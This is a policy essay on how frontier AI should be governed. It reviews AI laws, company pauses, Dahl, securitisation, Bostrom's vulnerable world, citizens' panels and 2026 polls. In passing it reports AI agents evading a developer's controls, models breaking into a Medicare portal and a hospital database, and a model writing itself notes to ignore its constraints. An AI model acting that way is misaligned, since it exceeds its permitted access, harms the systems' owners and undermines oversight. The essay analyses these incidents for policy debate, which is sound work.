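On 28 July, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which drew 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Amodei signed it. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" stopped any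 company from slowing down alone.

The letter did not commit anyone to stop anything, but it shows that more than a thousand people who work inside these companies, including some who run them, did not think the companies could manage this by themselves. OpenAI's management endorsed the letter, so few signatories were risking their jobs.

### What the law has added since 2023

Governments have passed or attempted several measures since 2023, and they differ greatly in force.

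| Measure | Who is covered | What it requires | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | Cooperation on understanding the risks of frontier AI | None | No legal force |
| US executive order 14110, October 2023 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | None set by the order itself | Revoked in January 2025 |
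| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU, normally those above 10²⁵ operations | Testing, reduction of serious risks, security, reports of serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025 and powers to fine in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | A published safety framework that the company must follow, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
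| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, defined much as in California | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order on state AI laws, December 2025 | States that regulate AI | The Justice Department must challenge state laws it considers unlawful or too burdensome | Loss of some federal broadband funds | Cannot itself cancel a state law |

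At a summit Britain held in November 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At a second summit, in Seoul, companies promised to set their own limits on acceptable risk and to hold back models they could not keep within those limits. Ahead of a third summit, OpenAI (2025) still described all of these commitments as voluntary. The promises did not prevent any of the incidents of 2026 or require anyone to disclose them. They did establish the practice of publishing safety frameworks, which later laws made mandatory.

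President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make AI developers report their training plans and test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Had it survived, federal officials might have seen early test results for models as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI could have met the reporting requirements in full without mentioning the Medicare portal.

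The European rules are the strictest. A company with revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market. A voluntary code that OpenAI has signed details companies' duties under the rules and gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved.

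That deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July, a day after it discovered what its agents were doing. The New York Times says Hugging Face had to tell OpenAI about it. The deadline could have saved 5 to 35 days in the Medicare portal case, but only if the breach counted as serious and the rules applied to the model. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the 19 cases happened during training or internal tests. Even a prompt report would have gone to officials in Brussels, who would have had no duty to pass it to the Australian government.

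California's law has a similar gap. Loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach and the cryptocurrency payment would almost certainly not qualify. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, since the agents evaded OpenAI's controls on a large scale. So might the unreleased model that wrote itself notes to ignore its constraints.

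The reports go confidentially to California's emergency services office, which publishes only an anonymized summary, starting in 2027. Officials therefore learn what the reports contain much sooner than the public does.

It also probably would not have protected the three researchers. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing certain safety staff for warning state or federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to investigate. METR is an outside evaluator, so it falls into neither group. The law protects researchers who report a specific and serious danger to the attorney general, but it may not protect them if they tell an outside evaluator, even one the company invited in. Legislators could close this gap by adding one sentence to the law.

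The bill that New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 was stronger than the final law. It listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" among the incidents to report, if the behavior showed an increased risk of critical harm. It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the text close to California's law, removed the ban on release and cut the fines from tens of millions of dollars to a few million. Compared with California's law, the amended version mainly adds a shorter reporting deadline and a new state office to receive the reports. It will come into force too late to apply to any of the events of 2026.

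Meanwhile, federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, though only Congress or the courts can override them. In November 2026 Amodei was still asking for a federal law that would let states set stricter rules, so whether federal law would override state laws seems to have remained unsettled. Overriding them without a federal replacement would remove the few duties to report AI incidents in American law without preventing any incidents.

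Ordinary criminal law may matter more than any of these measures. Australia bans unauthorised access to computers, and a government taskforce is considering whether the Medicare breach was an offence. But such laws usually depend on a person's intent, and no one at OpenAI seems to have intended the breach.

Existing AI law would therefore have brought a few of the 2026 incidents to officials' attention and prevented hardly any. The rule OpenAI made in autumn 2026 against live internet access in training would have done more, because the models that broke into the Medicare portal and the hospital database needed the internet to reach them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, says that its internal practices sometimes go beyond them, which seems true. But the rule on internet access binds only OpenAI, which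 can drop it.

### Restraint while rivals catch up

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in all, and Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks. Neither company collapsed or lost its place among the leaders, so a company can evidently stop for a few weeks and remain competitive. This record does not quite support Axios's description of the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which any company that slows down alone risks defeat, even if everyone might be safer slowing down together.

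Nobody has tested whether an AI company can sustain a pause for a year. Each of OpenAI's pauses ended when engineers had closed a particular gap. If a model had a flaw that nobody knew how to fix, the company would have to stay paused while its rivals caught up and overtook it. The pressure to resume would be enormous. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and by Axios's figures, about 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

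OpenAI itself has cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let companies be careful without falling behind, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to enact safety and security requirements. Someone who suspects regulatory capture will discount these requests, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that AI companies need no rules.

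Restraint by some companies also does little to restrain the others, and as Amodei pointed out, one careless company could endanger everybody. When Amodei, Altman and others called for a slowdown in September, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for continued rapid development.

The companies did worse at openness than at restraint, although openness was easier. Telling Australia about a break-in would have been far easier for OpenAI than stopping its best models for 11 days, yet it paused the models more promptly than it emailed Australia. One explanation is that a model escaping from a test threatens the company itself, while an undisclosed breach harms someone else. The case for binding law is therefore strongest on disclosure, where a company's interests differ most from the public's and legislators need the least technical knowledge. A law could require a company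 to tell the victim within days of discovering a break-in, however minor the damage. Because a deadline that starts at discovery gives companies a reason not to look for break-ins, the law could also require monitoring good enough to detect them.

The record is less decisive on whether governments should control training itself. Companies have improved their safeguards faster than legislatures could have written them, and the existing laws would have prevented almost none of the failures, partly because those laws are weak. No American official could have ordered OpenAI to stop in July, so nobody knows whether such an order would have come sooner or lasted longer than the company's pause.

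The case that AI companies restrain themselves would be much stronger if even one kept its best model switched off for many months because it could not show that the model was safe, while a rival took its customers. The fear of competition would then look exaggerated. It would also help if METR's staff published a damaging report and Anthropic acted on it and renewed their access. The case would be much weaker if a company's leaders overruled their own safety group after a competitor's launch, or if investigators found more incidents that staff had known about and kept quiet, like the German wiki. Evaluators could find out which of these happens if they had permanent access and a legal right to publish, but at present they have neither.

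## Whether the public, experts or emergency powers should decide

The existential danger from superhuman AI is a matter for politics because it threatens everyone, the acceptable level of risk is a value judgement, and only public authority can bind every developer. Only a legislature could give evaluators a legal right to publish what they find inside an AI company. Yudkowsky was wrong to argue, as he once did, that legislatures should keep out of such matters.

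Nobody can opt out of the risk from a machine that might kill everybody, and no company could ask eight billion people for permission to build one. A decision by elected institutions is the nearest practical substitute for everyone's consent. It is imperfect because a vote in one country doesn't bind the others, and people who are not yet born can't vote.

Suppose every expert agreed that a certain machine had a 1% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise cure most diseases. Their agreement would not settle whether to build it, since a dying patient might accept that risk and a healthy parent might reject it, even if both believed the experts. Britain's safety regulator faced a similar problem with nuclear power. After a public inquiry into a new reactor, it published a limit that allows a plant to expose a member of the public to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. Engineers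 can calculate whether a plant meets that limit, but not what the limit should be. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is roughly 1% a year, about 100 times the limit.

A careful company can stop its own work but not anyone else's. A legislature can bind every company in its territory, and governments can bind each other by treaty. Someone who expects governments to regulate badly may want the legislature to leave developers alone, but that would still be a political decision, and voters could reverse it.

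### Dahl on guardians

Even if the public is entitled to decide, it may decide badly. The political scientist Robert Dahl examined this problem in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*. *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture adapted from that book, describes guardianship as rule by a small group with superior knowledge and the virtue to use it for the common good. Plato wanted philosophers to rule because he thought they had both. Dahl thought nuclear weapons were the best argument for guardianship, since few decisions are as complex and none could harm as many people.

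There is a case for leaving decisions about superhuman AI to experts or emergency powers. Few voters or legislators can judge whether a safety test is sound. Some of the work has to stay secret, because a full account of how a company guards its models would help a thief. Events can also move too fast for a parliament to meet in time to stop a model from escaping.

In a 1953 essay quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2016), Dahl wrote that the political processes of democracy "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy". But by 1985 he had concluded that rule by expert guardians would be worse.

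One reason was that nuclear strategy is full of moral questions. Strategists must decide whether to aim at cities, whether to retaliate after their own country is destroyed, and whether surrender could ever be better than war. Dahl saw no reason to think weapons experts answer these questions better than other people, and he suspected that their work might dull their moral sense.

Experts also make practical mistakes that outsiders can foresee. The United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. The Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single warheads. As late as 1982, the American centre responsible for warning of a missile attack had no reliable backup power.

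Dahl's most original argument was about risk. He borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme would certainly save 200. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option. But when the experimenter describes the same options by the number of deaths, most people choose the gamble, and sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

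Dahl then compared two defence strategies. Under one, war is less likely but would kill nearly all Americans. Under the other, war is more likely but would kill about a quarter of them. If the chances of war were 10% and 40%, both strategies would have the same expected death toll, about a tenth of the population. Experts might be able to estimate those chances, but they have no special authority to say whether a country should prefer the smaller chance of losing nearly everyone.

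These arguments show that experts are fallible, but not that voters are wiser. The public had little part in the decision about warheads, so nobody knows whether it would have chosen better. Dahl's distinction between delegating authority and surrendering it is more useful. Voters who delegate authority can dismiss the officials who act for them, but if they surrender it to guardians, they can recover it only by revolution.

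Delegation can deal with most of the problems of difficulty, secrecy and speed. A legislature can let engineers design the tests, let a few of its members see secret results, and authorise an official to stop a dangerous training run immediately. It stays in control if it limits the official's powers beforehand, receives a report afterwards, and can replace the official.

Nuclear history shows how easily democratic control can weaken. Schaefer's (1986) *Review of Controlling Nuclear Weapons* reports that Dahl believed guardianship had already replaced democracy in practice, and that the remedy was to inform citizens much better. Van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* is more pessimistic, concluding that no approach to nuclear strategy makes the weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy. Secrecy also made it easier to expose thousands of civilians to radiation during French nuclear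 tests in Polynesia, according to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*.

Voters have more time to make decisions about AI than about nuclear war. A president might have minutes to respond to incoming missiles, but companies plan their largest training runs months ahead, so a legislature can debate in advance which runs to allow.

### How a danger leaves ordinary politics

Making a danger political does not guarantee that it will stay within ordinary politics. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how governments come to treat some problems as emergencies. They called the process securitisation:

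1. Someone with authority, such as a president, declares that something precious faces an existential threat. The precious thing may be a state, a nation's identity or the human species.
2. The speaker says that normal procedures are too slow or too weak, and asks for emergency measures such as secrecy or detention without trial.
3. The audience accepts this. If it doesn't, the speaker has tried to securitise the issue and failed.

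Securitisation theory is about how people treat a threat, whether it is real or imaginary. Buzan and his co-authors thought securitisation was sometimes unavoidable, but generally regarded it as a failure to deal with a problem by normal means.

Calling AI an existential danger might persuade a legislature to debate the subject, but it might also persuade it to hand the subject to soldiers and intelligence agencies. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) gives nuclear weapons as a warning. Fear of sudden war led the United States to build an enormous system of secrecy and give the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack.

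Cremer and Kemp call governments' habit of reaching for emergency powers the "Stomp Reflex". They cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where leaders had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. The finding is suggestive, but countries that give their leaders such powers may also differ in other ways that make disasters deadlier.

Fear of China has so far done more than fear of AI itself to make AI a security issue in American politics. It motivates both the chip controls and Trump's opposition to a slowdown. An emergency declared over China could lead to the government project Aschenbrenner wanted, and the public might then know less about superhuman AI than it does now.

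### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) presents the hardest case for anyone who wants to avoid emergency powers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and nobody knows how to undo an invention.

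His main example is "easy nukes". Before they did the research, physicists could not have known that an atomic bomb would be hard to build. If anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and a battery, a few of the millions of people able to do it would have wanted to, and cities could not have survived.

Bostrom hypothesized that some level of technology makes devastation almost certain unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will always want to cause destruction. He thought nobody should be confident that the hypothesis was false, though he did not claim it was true.

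If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, people could try to stop the dangerous technology, change what people want, police everyone extremely closely, or create effective global governance. Bostrom doubted that the first two would generally be enough. To illustrate extreme policing, he imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Officials would monitor the tags and could send police or drones to stop a crime before it happened, while AI watched the officials for abuses. He knew that a tyrant could misuse this system.

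Whether the surveillance system would be worth having depends on how much it would change the risks of extinction and tyranny, and on how bad tyranny would be. Suppose surveillance would halve the chance that a certain invention kills everyone, but would also carry a 20% chance of permanent tyranny. For a voter who considers permanent tyranny half as bad as extinction, that 20% chance is as bad as a 10% risk of extinction, so surveillance is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction without it is above 20%. For a voter who considers permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, the risk without surveillance would have to be above 40%.

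If nuclear weapons were easy to make, the risk of catastrophe would be close to 100%, and surveillance would clearly be the better choice. Bostrom's argument is sound for that case, but the odds are rarely so clear for real technologies. Weighing the risk of catastrophe against surveillance also requires a judgement about tyranny that no expert can make for other people.

Superhuman AI is not yet an easy nuke, because governments can watch the largest data centres and leave private citizens alone. But this could change quickly. A single H100 chip would take 7,900 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, then in about eight years one chip could do the equivalent work within a year. If it fell sixtyfold each year, one chip could do so in little more than two years. A government that wanted to prevent the work would then have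 to watch every owner of a good chip.

Waiting could therefore make Bostrom's dilemma worse. Limits on a few dozen sites now might allow time to find safeguards that don't require watching everyone. But that time would soon run out without the limits on research that MIRI also proposes, which are intrusive too.

### Whether the response could be the greater danger

Cremer and Kemp argue that efforts to reduce existential risk can create risks of their own, which they call response risk. They object that an aspiring autocrat could cite Bostrom's surveillance proposal as expert support. They also found little or no evidence that mass surveillance had prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. Finally, they argue that the organisations most likely to create extreme dangers, such as armed forces and large technology companies, are often the ones that would run the surveillance. This last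 objection is especially strong for AI, since the freedom tags in Bostrom's system would need powerful AI to work.

They also complain that Bostrom dismisses the simpler option of not developing the technology. As evidence that restraint can work, they cite a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research.

Cremer and Kemp think one cause of these problems is that a small, unrepresentative group defined the field. Under Bostrom's definition, a peaceful and fair society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, which few people would accept. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. They want citizens' assemblies to consider policies before governments adopt them.

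Bostrom's defenders can reply that his recommendation was conditional. He was discussing what would be needed if nuclear weapons were easy to make, and describing a terrible choice is not the same as advocating one side of it. That is fair, but Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom wrote in the article's box of policy implications that some dangers would require real-time worldwide surveillance. Politicians who read only the box could easily miss the condition.

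A more serious reply is that inaction carries risks too, and that enforcing Cremer and Kemp's preferred bans would require inspecting data centres and perhaps questioning researchers. Weather weapons were also of limited use, so armies lost little by giving them up.

Concern about extinction does not depend on Bostrom's vision of the future either. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives of people alive now, already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

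Democracy may also be a weaker safeguard than Cremer and Kemp suggest. They rely partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups of the best individual problem-solvers. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that the result has very little bearing on real groups. Elected politicians have the Stomp Reflex too. The Senate voted 98 to 1 for the Patriot Act, which Cremer and Kemp cite and which expanded American surveillance 45 days after the attacks of September 2001.

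Their charge still gives legislators a good way to choose between measures. If an order to halt a training run turns out to be a mistake, the one company it affects can resume. A system that records everyone's conversations affects the whole population, and the people who run it can use it against anyone who tries to end it. A legislature could let officials issue halt orders that expire after, say, thirty days unless the legislature renews them, without giving those officials any power over private citizens.

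### Citizens' panels

At the 2003 hearing of the House Committee on Science, Langdon Winner asked Congress to create small panels of ordinary citizens with no stake in the outcome, chosen much like juries. They would study documents, question researchers, hear arguments from several sides and write reports with policy advice. He suggested starting with whether military nanotechnology would make people safer and whether industrial nanotechnology would create or destroy jobs.

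Winner thought early consultation would help technologists as well. The planners of American nuclear power had avoided public discussion of its costs, safety and waste. When those problems became widely known in the 1970s and 1980s, public support collapsed.

Dana Rohrabacher objected that panels would produce "more quagmires rather than fewer" and give a platform to "the very nuts" whom scientists were trying to overcome. He also distrusted anyone who claimed to know the public interest. Winner replied that scientists and engineers can explain how a technology works, but have no special ability to say what it will mean to the people who live with it.

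Rohrabacher has reason to distrust the organisers, who choose the witnesses and write the questions. There is less reason to distrust the members, because a lottery is no more likely to pick a crank than anybody else. People who accept an invitation may care more about the subject than those who refuse, but organisers can partly correct for this by balancing members' age, education and opinions.

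The nanotechnology law of 2003 mentioned citizens' panels as one way to hold public discussions. In 2008 researchers funded by the National Science Foundation brought together 74 people at six sites to consider technologies for enhancing human abilities. The participants read background material, questioned experts online and wrote reports, which had no legal force and generally favoured treating illness over enhancing healthy people.

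During the week of the Bletchley summit in 2023, the British group Connected by Data convened eleven people chosen by lottery. They attended public events, talked to experts and called for a global AI body that would include citizens as well as governments and specialists. In early 2024 the Belgian government gathered 60 randomly selected people for three weekends, and they wrote nine messages to European leaders about AI's place in society. These panels suggest that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly, but neither was asked to decide whether anyone should build superhuman AI.

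Ireland's citizens' assembly provides better evidence about a hard moral question. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly chosen citizens heard doctors, lawyers and campaigners on abortion, and 64% of those voting favoured allowing it without restriction as to reason. Parliament then called a referendum, and 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly's result was close to the country's, and voters made the final decision. A panel on superhuman AI would face much more technical uncertainty, but it could advise on how much risk is acceptable and what evidence would justify stopping development.

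### What the polls of autumn 2026 found

In a late September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said at about the right speed and 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

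The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It found 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, the widely reported 73% in total. Someone who put the chance at 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned about what "could potentially" happen, so the figure does not mean that 73% expect a catastrophe. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

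People who agree about the danger can still disagree about policy. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but only 48% wanted to pause its development, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). So at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose a pause.

Poll questions that mention a trade-off are more informative. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In a December 2025 survey reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten chose careful development over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But "careful" is a mild word, and the question did not cover what people would give up if China took the lead.

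The September polls followed weeks of news about dangerous AI agents and executives' calls for a slowdown, so some of the worry may fade. But many people already wanted a slower pace. In July 2023, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), though the institute that commissioned it favoured caution. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view, almost the same as the autumn result. Pew also let people say they were not sure, and 16% did.

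Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* points out that majority opinion is a poor guide to how likely extinction is. The polls are better evidence of what people value. They give a legislature good reason to think most Americans want more caution, but it can't use them to determine where to set a training limit.

They also do not show whom Americans trust to decide. In the Fox survey, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In total, 61% chose a public authority, but none of the three came close to a majority.

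### Whether AI is becoming partisan

Axios reported in 2023 that three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten human existence. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that liberals have since become more worried than conservatives, whose concern has hardly changed. Polls vary more on how far the parties differ over the pace of AI. YouGov (2026) found them close together around the start of June, but an AP-NORC poll found them much further apart in September. Pointer (2026) gives the exact party figures from the AP-NORC poll in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*.

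| Poll | View | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| YouGov, around 1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | 14 |
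| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

"Left" and "right" mean liberals and conservatives in the YouGov comparison with 2023, people who voted for each side in 2024 in the Politico poll, and Democrats and Republicans in the others. The pollsters also worded their questions differently, so these differences may explain part of the rise from 5 points in June to 22 in September. The comparison with 2023 is stronger evidence because it comes from one pollster and tracks the same concern.

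The issue is therefore becoming partisan, though more than half of Republicans still think AI is developing too fast. Party leaders may widen the gap, since voters often adopt the positions of politicians they already support. In September the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Trump rejected the idea. But neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

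Partisanship is a bigger problem for limits on superhuman AI than for a law that has to work only once, because the limits might have to last for decades. Suppose one party supports a limit, the other would repeal it at the first opportunity, and each has an even chance of winning every presidential election. The limit then has about a 3% chance of surviving five elections. If both parties broadly accept it, and it has a 90% chance of surviving each election, its chance of surviving all five is about 59%. This calculation understates how hard it is to repeal a law, which takes Congress as well as a president, but a new president can revoke an executive order in a day, as happened to Biden's order on AI.

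Other governments, such as China's, would have little reason to give up a large training run in return for an American promise that the next president might abandon. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. By contrast, the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, by 83 votes to 0 in 1988, and the country has stayed in it ever since.

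Supporters of limits should therefore start with measures that both Republicans and Democrats want, even if activists in both parties want stronger ones. Independent safety standards are the best candidate, because the 86% who support them must include most voters of both parties.
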